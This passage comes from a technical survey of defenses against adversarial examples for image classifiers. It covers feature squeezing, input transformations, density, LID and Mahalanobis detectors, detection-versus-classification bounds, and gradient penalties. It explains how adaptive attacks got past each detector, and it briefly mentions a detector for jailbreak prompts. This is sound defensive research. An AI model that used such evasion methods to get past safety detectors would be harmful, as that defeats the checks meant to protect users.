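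If pixel values are spread evenly, about 22% of the pixels jump, each by 0.143, and the average change is still 0.031. Under the linearity view, this helps the defender little, because the many small contributions to the dot product still add up to the same total on average. MNIST is an exception because nearly all its pixels are close to 0 or 1, so rounding them to one bit removes almost any change smaller than 0.5. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this raised accuracy against the L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0% to 100% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points.

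Their second squeezer, a median filter, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. This removes a single white pixel among eight dark ones, but if an attacker brightens the whole window by 0.03, the median also rises by 0.03. The filter should therefore work best against attacks that change a few pixels a lot, such as the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimizes the number of changed pixels.

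The table gives Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, based on 100 images for each attack. The basic iterative method repeats FGSM in small steps. The two Carlini-Wagner attacks targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability.

| Attack | Average L2 norm of the change | Accuracy without a squeezer | With 4-bit color | With a 2×2 median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.86 | 15% | 21% | 38% |
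| Basic iterative method | 0.37 | 8% | 29% | 56% |
| DeepFool | 0.24 | 2% | 72% | 83% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.36 | 0% | 84% | 83% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 2.53 | 0% | 10% | 85% |
| None (clean test images) | – | 94.8% | 93.1% | 89.3% |

Xu and colleagues suspected that the squeezers did poorly against FGSM and the iterative method because those attacks make larger changes. Their measurements don't fully support this. The iterative method's changes had about the same Euclidean length as those of the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, yet rounding corrected far fewer of them. A more likely reason is that the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that reaches a distant class, while the iterative method uses its whole budget to raise the loss, so its images probably lie deeper in the wrong class's region.

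Xu and colleagues did not recommend a squeezer as a defense on its own. They used several to detect attacks, by comparing the network's probabilities g for the original and squeezed images:

score = ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁.

If the probabilities for two classes change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 1.4. The detector uses the highest score among the squeezers and rejects the input if that score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of clean images would exceed it. The detector caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, but only 21% of the FGSM examples on CIFAR-10.

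Those attacks ignored the detector. Warren He and colleagues, in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), added the detector's score to the quantity that the Carlini-Wagner attack minimizes. They defeated the individual squeezers and the combined detector, and concluded that combining weak defenses does not produce a strong one. Xu and colleagues reran the attack on their MNIST detector with a much lower threshold, and the attack's success rate fell from the reported 100% to 68%. When they also limited the change in each pixel to 0.3, the rate fell to 1%.

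The 1% figure is weak evidence of robustness, because rounding gives no useful gradient and this attack dealt with that only by restarting from random points. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) used stronger settings of existing attacks to get past the detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with little visible distortion.

### Total variation and quilting

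*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) compared five transformations on ImageNet. The three simple ones were averaging predictions over 30 random crops, rounding pixel values to three bits, and JPEG compression. The other two rebuilt the image.

Total variation minimization keeps a random half of the pixels and looks for a simple image z that agrees with them:

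minimize ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ·TV(z).

M is 1 for kept pixels and 0 for the rest, λ sets the strength of the smoothing, and TV(z) adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. Four gray pixels of 0.5 in a row have a total variation of 0. If an attacker changes them to 0.53, 0.47, 0.53 and 0.47, the total variation rises to 0.18, and the minimization tends to flatten them. An edge from 0.2 to 0.8 contributes 0.6 whether it is sharp or gradual, so edges mostly survive.

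Image quilting replaces each small patch of the input with a similar one from a database of a million patches, all cut from clean images. The classifier receives none of the attacker's pixels, but those pixels still determine which patches it receives.

For each transformation, Guo and colleagues retrained a network on transformed images. They then attacked these networks directly but left the transformation out of the attack. The changes averaged 6% of an image's L2 norm. With cropping, total variation minimization or quilting, accuracy was 31% to 50% against four attacks, compared with 65% to 70% on clean images. Rounding and JPEG gave weak protection in this test. When the attacker had targeted only an ordinary network, quilting stopped 80% to 90% of the attacks.

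Guo and colleagues argued that their two best defenses were strong because they used randomness and were difficult to differentiate through. Both properties can cause gradient masking.

### How attacks pass through

A linear classifier shows why blurring cannot shut out an attacker who knows about it. If the matrix B blurs the image, the score of a changed image is

w·B(x + η) = w·Bx + (Bᵀw)·η.

The attacker can treat Bᵀw as the new weight vector and choose η = ε·sign(Bᵀw). This shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Bᵀw. Blurring reduces the shift only where neighboring weights have opposite signs and cancel. The new perturbation is smoother than the old one, so it survives the blur.

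Rounding and quilting block the gradient but leave an ordinary image nearly unchanged, so Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation works against them. Athalye and colleagues used it against rounding and JPEG compression, Expectation over Transformation against random crops, and both methods together against total variation minimization and quilting. They limited changes to 1% of the image's L2 norm, the smallest limit Guo and colleagues had considered. The strongest defenses had kept more than 60% accuracy at that limit, but the new attacks reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label every time. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged that the defense might hold up better if the attacker did not know the exact quilting process.

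### Whether adversarial changes are high-frequency

The early success of blurring and JPEG compression helped spread the belief that adversarial changes are high-frequency. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, objected that these experiments lack a control. Researchers cannot remove the low frequencies for comparison, because they carry much of the information about the label.

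Maiya and colleagues measured which frequencies in the adversarial change most affect a network's output. High frequencies had the most effect on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and adversarial training shifted this sensitivity toward low ones. For ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet, the most influential frequencies were low to middle even without adversarial training. They also restricted the PGD attack to one frequency at a time. High-frequency attacks worked better on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and low-frequency attacks on the adversarially trained one.

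Another of their experiments may explain why the datasets differ. They randomly removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from images and trained networks on the results. Accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network could evidently rely on finer detail, which is also where attacks on it were most effective.

*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that the frequencies of adversarial changes depend on the model as well as the dataset. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, these changes still did serious damage after a filter removed either their high or their low frequencies. Blurring the input therefore removes only part of what makes the change harmful.

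*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) used wavelets, which repeatedly split an image into a coarse version and finer details. Across three datasets, four networks and two attacks, the adversarial and clean images differed most in the finer parts of the coarse bands. The paper compared the images by cosine similarity within each band. This similarity also drops when the image has little content in a band, so it doesn't directly measure the size of the change. None of the wavelets tested completely separated the adversarial change from the image.

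## Detecting adversarial inputs as anomalies

If adversarial examples come from outside the distribution of ordinary data, a test for unusual inputs should flag them. The system could then reject them or ask a person to look, even if the defender cannot repair the classifier. MagNet's reconstruction test relies on this inference, as do many detectors that measure how unusual an input is without trying to clean it.

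### Why an improbable input can look normal

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) gave a general argument that statistical tests can detect adversarial examples. The adversarial examples of a class form their own distribution. If it matched the distribution the classifier had learned, the classifier would label them correctly. The two distributions must therefore differ, and a suitable statistical test will find the difference given enough samples.

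Adversarial inputs can be improbable as a set even if the probability density is normal at each one, so a detector may not be able to recognize a single adversarial image. In the rational-number analogy, the rationals have a total probability of zero, yet a smooth density has almost the same value at a rational number as at its irrational neighbors. A defender also has to learn the density from examples, and the learned density may be wrong away from the training data.

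Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found a failure of this kind. They trained Glow, a generative model that computes an exact density, on CIFAR-10 and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46, and the house numbers averaged 2.39. Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical house-number image a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. PixelCNN and variational autoencoders also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers.

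*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) attributes such failures to the difference between density and probability. A model can assign very high density to a region so thin that it contains almost no probability, which is why the model never generates images from that region. The paper's detector therefore also estimates how many dimensions the region around an input has, and it clearly outperformed likelihood alone.

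Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a perfect density model would not solve the problem either, because density depends on how the data are represented. Suppose a number x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout. If someone records y = x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2√y), and values near 0 look far more typical than values near 1.

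These results concern unfamiliar images, not adversarial ones. In the PixelDefend experiments, PixelCNN did give adversarial examples a low probability. But Song and colleagues noted that it easily detects only changes that lower an image's probability, so an attacker could look for changes that raise it.

### Distance from the training data

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. They measured density in the network's last hidden layer, where they expected the classes to have simpler shapes than in pixel space. If the network labels an input x as class t, its score is

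K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖²/σ²), summed over the training images s of class t.

Here φ is the output of the last hidden layer, and σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. A low score means x is far from the training images with the label the classifier gave it. Radial basis units build a similar response into the classifier itself.

Feinman and colleagues expected this test to fail for an adversarial example that lies close to the wrong class, and they illustrated the case with one of Szegedy and colleagues' pockets. They therefore added a second measure. They ran the network 50 times with dropout left on and computed

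U(x) = (average of ‖pᵢ‖²) − ‖average of pᵢ‖²,

where pᵢ is the list of class probabilities from run i. U is zero if all runs agree, and 0.5 if half the runs are certain of one class and half of another.

A detector that combined the two measures reached an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. The AUC is the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. Some of the normal images contained random noise. The two measures complemented each other. When an iterative attack on CIFAR-10 continued well past the decision boundary, the network was more certain about the adversarial image than about the original in 96% of cases, but the density was lower in 98.8%.

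Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, objected that two points can have the same density in very different surroundings. They looked at how fast the number of neighbors grows with distance. On a flat m-dimensional sheet, the number within a distance r grows as rᵐ, so the growth rate reveals m. For an input with k nearest neighbors at distances r₁ to r_k, they estimated the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) as

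LID(x) = −1 / (average of log(rᵢ/r_k)).

Neighbors at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from a point give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimate of 1.7. If they are at 2, 2.8, 3.5 and 4, more of them are near the outer edge, and the estimate rises to 3.4. Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have a higher LID because an attacker can use every dimension of the input space, while natural images vary in only a few. In their two-dimensional illustration, an adversarial point and a normal one both had a kernel density of 0.92, but the adversarial point had an LID of 4.36 and the normal one 1.53.

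Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance. They computed the average feature vector μ_c of each class c, along with a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes, and scored an input by

M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

where f(x) is the input's feature vector. The matrix Σ⁻¹ divides each direction by its variance. A shift of 1 adds 100 to the squared distance in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.01 where it is 10. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal CIFAR-10 images, a detector that combined this score from several layers caught 95.8% of Carlini-Wagner examples, compared with 82.9% for LID.

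### Principal components, samples and trained detectors

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, worked directly on the pixels. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks the directions in input space by how much the training images vary along them. Hendrycks and Gimpel computed

z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀx,

where the columns of U are these directions and Λ holds the variances. The last entries of z measure how much of the image lies in directions that natural images barely use. Adversarial images had unusually scattered values there. This measure separated FGSM examples perfectly from clean images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet, and it reached an AUC of at least 92% for an iterative attack. When Hendrycks and Gimpel required the attack to keep the scatter normal, it failed on every MNIST digit and on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images.

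Grosse and colleagues compared whole samples of images using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a function's average on one sample and its average on the other, over a chosen set of smooth functions. On MNIST, 50 FGSM examples were enough for reliable detection. But the test failed to detect even a sample of 500 examples made for a decision tree, in which the attack had changed about one pixel per image. The test also does not identify which images in a sample are adversarial.

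Grosse and colleagues trained a classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. It put more than 99% of FGSM examples in that class, and 84% of examples from an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. Its accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) left the classifier unchanged and attached a small detector network to one of its middle layers. On CIFAR-10, the detector was more than 90% accurate against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 10%. They suggested that the detector recognizes movement off the data manifold toward a nearby, tilted decision boundary. This works only if attacks move inputs in regular directions. The linearity view also predicts regular directions, so the detector's success does not favor either explanation.

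Metzen and colleagues also tested an attacker who used the gradients of both networks, raising

(1 − s)·(classifier's loss) + s·(detector's loss).

With s at 0.3 or 0.4, the detector did little better than chance, while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. Training the detector against such attacks kept its accuracy above 70% for every s, but the tests used only the paper's own attack and limited changes to one brightness step per pixel.

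### Carlini and Wagner's test of ten detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used MNIST and CIFAR-10 to re-examine ten detectors from seven papers. They considered three attackers: one who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows it completely, and one who knows its type and how the defender trained it but not its parameters. All three used the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack to produce a chosen wrong label.

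| Detector | Result when the attacker was unaware of it | Average L2 change needed by an attacker who knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Additional class | MNIST: caught 98.5% | MNIST: 2.26, up from 2.05 |
| Detector network on a middle layer | CIFAR-10: caught 81%, with 28% false alarms | CIFAR-10: 0.227, up from 0.169 |
| Kernel density | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 3.81, up from 2.05 |
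| Dropout uncertainty | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 3.68, up from 2.05; CIFAR-10: 1.1, about five times the undefended figure |
| Blurring over 3×3 pixels | 80% of low-confidence adversarial examples no longer fooled the classifier | No increase |

To attack a separate detector network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into one function with an additional class. That class's score was

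(Z_D(x) + 1)·(highest class score),

where Z_D is positive when the detector flags x. The additional class then wins exactly when the detector would reject the input, so an ordinary attack that aims for one of the other classes has to fool both networks. This worked every time against a detector that resembled Grosse and colleagues' additional class.

The same method failed against dropout uncertainty, which still caught 60% of the examples. Carlini and Wagner then searched for changes that would fool many copies of the network, each with different units randomly removed. When all the copies agree on the wrong label, the uncertainty is low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. They considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, although the changes needed to fool it were still invisible on CIFAR-10.

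The PCA detector relied on a peculiarity of MNIST, whose border pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last principal components therefore consist mostly of border pixels and have almost no variance, so any attack that changes the border looks extremely unusual. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images in these components. Even on MNIST, an attacker could evade the detector by changing only the higher-ranked components. Another detector applied PCA to the hidden layers, but its first stage caught only 62% of adversarial digits with 37% false alarms.

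The maximum mean discrepancy did not detect Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples, even with 100 digits or 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Grosse and colleagues had needed only 50 digits to detect FGSM examples, but their changes had an L2 norm of up to 7.7, compared with about 2 for Carlini and Wagner's.

On CIFAR-10, the nearest adversarial example had a higher kernel density than the original image 80% of the time, although the attacker had not tried to raise it. Feinman and colleagues had earlier found a lower density than the original for 92% of their Carlini-Wagner examples on the same dataset, but they had used the L0 version of the attack and made much larger changes to the images. Only some attacks, therefore, produce adversarial examples with low density in feature space.

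Carlini and Wagner concluded that there were "no known intrinsic properties" that separate adversarial examples from natural images. This weakens the evidence that detectors had seemed to provide for the view that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, since an attacker could remove each supposed sign of abnormality. It does not rule out that view, because a better measure of distance from the manifold might still reveal such examples. Hendrycks and Gimpel had predicted that evading detectors would force attackers to make more noticeable changes. This was partly true on MNIST, where people could begin to see the changes that defeated the kernel density detector, but not on CIFAR-10.

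### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier detection can be than classification. Detection seems easier because a detector only has to flag that something is wrong. Suppose a classifier with a detector labels an image x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within a distance ε of x. A defender can use this system to build a classifier without a reject option that correctly labels every input within ε/2 of x.

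The new classifier first runs the detector on the attacker's input x′. If the detector accepts x′, the classifier returns the label of x′. If not, the classifier searches within ε/2 of x′ for an input that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. Such an input must exist, because the original image x is within ε/2 of x′. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label must be correct. Tramèr compared this to a result in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

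The new classifier is impractical because it must search for an accepted input near x′, an optimization problem over a neural network that may take an infeasible amount of computation. But the construction needs no additional training data. Tramèr argued that robust classification seems to be limited by a lack of data, not of computing power, so a detector that implies a classifier more robust than any known should be doubted even if nobody can run that classifier. He acknowledged that nobody knows whether enough computation at test time could make classifiers more robust.

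Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier far more robust than any known one. Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis results on CIFAR-10 implied at least 81% robust accuracy at a budget of 10/255, where the best classifier reached 59%. The LID results on MNIST implied 99% at an L2 distance of 2.1, where the best classifier reached 72%. Tramèr treated the detectors' results as worst-case claims, but most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and some of their creators may not have intended such claims.

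An adaptive test can also support an implausible claim if the attack is weak. One detector in the survey appeared to work on MNIST against adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have replaced the original image with that one.

Detection can still be useful despite the theorem, because the detector covers twice the distance. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. This detector is equally impractical and may reject more clean images. Defenses with mathematical guarantees fit the pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, the best such classifier guaranteed 39% accuracy at 4/255, and a detector guaranteed 37% at 8/255. The proof does not cover attacks that place a visible patch on an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size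 does not behave like a distance.

### Detectors against attackers with limited knowledge

The case for detectors is strongest when the attacker knows less about the system. Metzen and colleagues pointed out that a system often has to show users the classifier's output but can hide the detector's, which makes the detector's gradient harder to obtain. A face-recognition system could respond to a detector's warning by asking a person to check the identity. Grosse and colleagues found that their additional class caught adversarial examples made on a substitute model more often than those made directly on the defended model. It caught 60% of these transferred examples in the worst case and more than 90% in many other cases.

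Carlini and Wagner's results suggest that most of this protection comes from secrecy, not the detector. They gave the attacker half of the MNIST training images and the defender the other half to train on. Transferred examples fooled an undefended classifier 98% of the time, with an average L2 change of 5.1. Against a classifier with the additional class, the success rate was the same and the change rose only to 5.3. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that LID was ineffective on adversarial examples made from another network.

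Researchers still use these statistics, and not only for images. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance to flag jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get around a language model's safety training. The paper reports that this works well across several types of jailbreak.

False alarms also limit a detector's value when attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is adversarial and a detector catches 95.8% of attacks but wrongly flags 5% of normal images, the rates Lee and colleagues reported. Among 100,000 inputs, it would flag about 96 adversarial ones and 4,995 normal ones, so about one in every 53 flagged inputs would be an attack.

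## Contractive and Jacobian penalties

Gu and Rigazio's cleaning autoencoder had made classifiers easier to fool. They then tried to make the classifier's own output nearly constant around each training image. They used a penalty from the contractive autoencoder, which researchers had developed to learn features before anyone reported adversarial examples in deep networks.

### The contractive autoencoder

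Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, trained an autoencoder to minimize

‖x − A(x)‖² + λ·‖J(x)‖_F².

A(x) is the reconstruction of the input x, and J(x) is the Jacobian of the code, the matrix of derivatives of each code unit with respect to each pixel. The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For one layer of sigmoid units with outputs hᵢ and weights Wᵢⱼ, the penalty works out to

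‖J(x)‖_F² = Σᵢ (hᵢ(1 − hᵢ))²·Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ².

The penalty falls when the weights shrink, and also when the units saturate, because hᵢ(1 − hᵢ) is close to zero when hᵢ is near 0 or 1.

The penalty favors a code that changes little with the input, but the autoencoder needs different codes to rebuild different training images, so its code must vary along the data manifold. Reconstruction does not require the code to vary in any other direction. Rifai and colleagues found that the code stayed sensitive to variation along the manifold and became insensitive to most directions perpendicular to it. This insensitivity is useful for defense if adversarial examples lie off the manifold.

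### The Deep Contractive Network

In a classifier, the classification loss replaces the reconstruction error, since the outputs have to differ between classes. Gu and Rigazio's ideal objective for a network with output y was

loss + λ·‖∂y/∂x‖_F.

They considered this too expensive to compute during training. Their Deep Contractive Network instead penalizes each layer separately:

loss + Σⱼ λⱼ·‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖_F,

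where hⱼ is the output of layer j and h₀ is the image. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole network is the product of the layers' Jacobians, and its norm is at most the product of their norms. If every layer is flat at an image, so is the network. But a network can be flat even though its layers are steep.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and both layers are linear near some image. The first layer multiplies one coordinate by 3 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. The network multiplies both coordinates by 0.3, so its Jacobian has a norm of √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42. Each layer's norm is √(3² + 0.1²) ≈ 3, and their product, about 9, overstates the network's slope by a factor of about 21. Penalizing the layers' norms would keep shrinking the weights of a network that is already flat, including weights it needs to tell the classes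 apart.

Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that their version of the penalty may miss the best solution to the ideal objective and limits what the network can learn. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, added that the penalty is hard to compute efficiently for wide layers and tends to lower test accuracy. They instead used a penalty that pushes units into saturation.

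Gu and Rigazio applied their penalty to the same four MNIST classifiers as before and attacked each one with L-BFGS.

| Classifier | Clean error: without / with the penalty | Distortion: without / with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.8% / 2.3% | 0.084 / 0.107 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 1.6% / 2.0% | 0.087 / 0.102 |
| Autoencoder-based, 400 units | 2.0% / 2.0% | 0.098 / 0.106 |
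| Convolutional | 0.9% / 1.2% | 0.095 / 0.106 |

The attack still fooled every network on every digit, but it needed changes 27% larger for the smallest network and 8% to 17% larger for the others. This is better than the autoencoder, which had roughly halved the required distortion, but the result comes from a single gradient-based attack. The convolutional network also made a third more errors on clean digits.

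Adding noise during training, a simpler method, achieved much of the contractive penalty's gain. For the network with two layers of 200 units, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training images raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.095, with a clean error of 1.8%. Noise in every layer raised it to 0.099, with a clean error of 2.0%. The contractive penalty raised it to 0.102, also with a clean error of 2.0%, and combining the penalty with input noise raised it to 0.108, with a clean error of 2.2%.

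The similarity has a mathematical reason. If n is weak noise with standard deviation σ, the output changes by about Jn, where J is now the Jacobian of the whole network. The average squared length of that change is

σ²·‖J‖_F².

Training a network to give the same output despite weak noise penalizes the whole Jacobian, which is what Gu and Rigazio originally wanted to do. They knew of this equivalence but chose a fixed penalty because training with noise requires many passes through the data.

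### Double backpropagation

There was already a cheaper way to penalize the slope of a whole network. In the early 1990s Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun had proposed double backpropagation, which minimizes

L(x, y) + λ·‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂²,

where L is the loss and y the correct label. The Jacobian of a ten-class network has ten rows, one for each output, but the input gradient is a single vector that combines them. One backward pass computes it, and another pass back through that computation shows how to change the weights to shrink it. Drucker and LeCun wanted better accuracy on new data, not protection from an attacker.

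Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tried the method as a defense on MNIST, photographs of house numbers, and images of letters. Their networks resisted FGSM examples made for other models. At budgets above 0.3, they generally did better than networks trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3. But the networks seemed vulnerable to FGSM examples made for them, and those examples fooled all the other models too. Ross and Doshi-Velez had also chosen λ based on accuracy on transferred FGSM examples, so the experiment is better evidence about transfer than about white-box robustness.

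When attacks continued until the network gave a chosen label, the altered digits often looked like the chosen digit. The new label was then arguably correct, so counting it as an error would understate how well the defense worked.

The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss can be small even when the logits are steep, because it almost vanishes when the network gives the correct class a probability near 1 (see the formula for gradient masking). A network can therefore lower the input-gradient penalty partly by becoming more confident. Jacobian regularization avoids this by penalizing the derivatives of the class scores themselves. In 2017, Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko proposed a version that penalizes the gradients of the differences between class scores, because the predicted label changes when one of those differences changes sign.

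A smaller Jacobian of the logits doesn't always mean a more robust network. Dividing every logit by ten makes the Jacobian ten times smaller, but it also makes the correct class's lead ten times smaller, so the decision boundary stays where it was. The Jacobian's size therefore has to be judged relative to that lead.

### The link to adversarial training

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out how gradient penalties relate to training on adversarial examples. If the loss is nearly linear around an image, the most damaging change η within an L-infinity budget of ε is the FGSM step. Each pixel then raises the loss by ε times the absolute value of its derivative, so

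max L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + ε·‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁,

where the L1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. For a CIFAR-10 image whose 3,072 derivatives have an average size of 0.01, the L1 norm is about 31. A budget of 8/255 then raises the loss by almost 1.

FGSM training, in the form Goodfellow and colleagues used, averages the loss on an image with the loss on its FGSM version. Substituting the approximation gives

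½L(x) + ½L(x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x))) ≈ L(x) + (ε/2)·‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁.

To first order, FGSM training is an L1 penalty on the input gradient. If the budget limits the perturbation's L2 norm instead of its L∞ norm, the worst perturbation points along the gradient and raises the loss by ε·‖∇ₓL(x)‖₂. Training on these perturbations corresponds to double backpropagation, except that Drucker and LeCun's penalty squares the norm.

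Adversarial training produces small gradients. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) measured them in two published versions of the Swin transformer, a modern image network. The average L1 norm was 3,892 in the ordinary version and 37 in the adversarially trained one, even though the training did not penalize the gradient directly.

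Two opposed accounts of adversarial examples led to nearly the same remedy because both methods reduce the slope at the training images. Gu and Rigazio attributed adversarial examples to blind spots around the data and tried to flatten the network there. Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed excessive linearity, trained on the examples that a linear approximation finds. The accounts differ on why the slope is large and how far the mislabeled regions extend, but neither method's objective measures those things.

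The approximation fits the linearity view better, because it holds only if the loss is close to linear over a distance of ε. If the wrong labels were confined to tiny pockets, the gradient at the image would contain little information about them, and penalizing it could leave them in place. Under the pocket view, the only reason to penalize the gradient is the separate claim that networks are too steep.

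### Where the approximation breaks

A network can be flat at an image and steep a short distance away. Suppose a change of size t in some direction raises the loss by

0.01·t + 50·max(0, t − 0.01).

At t = 0 the slope of the loss is 0.01, so for a perturbation budget of 0.03 the first-order estimate of the increase in loss is 0.0003. The true increase is 1.0, because a ReLU switches on at t = 0.01. FGSM training would account for this increase because it computes the loss at the end of the step, but a gradient penalty would not, because it uses only the slope at t = 0.

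Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, made the condition precise. Let m be the correct class's lead over the next class, g the gradient of that lead, and ω(ε) the largest error of the linear approximation over changes of size up to ε. No change of that size can flip the label if

m − ω(ε) ≥ ε·‖g‖,

where the norm of g is L1 for an L-infinity budget and L2 for an L2 budget. The network needs a large lead, a small gradient and a small approximation error, and a gradient penalty directly controls only the gradient.

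Their own penalty partly covers the approximation error as well. Instead of computing the gradient's length exactly, they took a step of size h = 0.01 along a direction d set by the gradient and penalized

((L(x + h·d) − L(x))/h)².

This measures the actual change in the loss over a short distance, so it also reflects some of the loss's curvature. They tested the result with four attacks, including one that uses no gradients, and used the closest adversarial example that any of them found. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for ReLU networks.

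| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 hours |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 hours |
| PGD training with a budget of 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 hours |
| PGD training with a budget of 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 hours |

Finlay and Oberman called the penalty competitive with adversarial training. This was true at the small budget, but at 8/255 the penalized network trailed the network trained for that budget by 13 points, although it was 7 points more accurate on clean images. Gradient masking is a less likely explanation for the gains because the tests included an attack that doesn't use gradients, though these tests were run before AutoAttack existed.

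Their robustness condition gave no firm guarantee in practice, because they could only estimate ω(ε) by sampling. For the penalized network, the estimate implied an error rate of at most 55.3% at 8/255, but their attacks raised it to 58.7%.

Gradient penalties had performed poorly on ImageNet until Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried an L1 penalty on a Swin transformer and tested the network with AutoAttack. Swin transformers use GELUs, which are smooth versions of the ReLU.

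| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L1 gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training with three PGD steps | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The penalized network was trained without adversarial examples, using about 60% as much computation as adversarial training. It trailed the adversarially trained network by 0.4 points at the smallest perturbation budget and by 4.5 points at the largest. One would expect the gap to widen with a first-order approximation, though the adversarially trained network also had the advantage of being trained for the largest budget.

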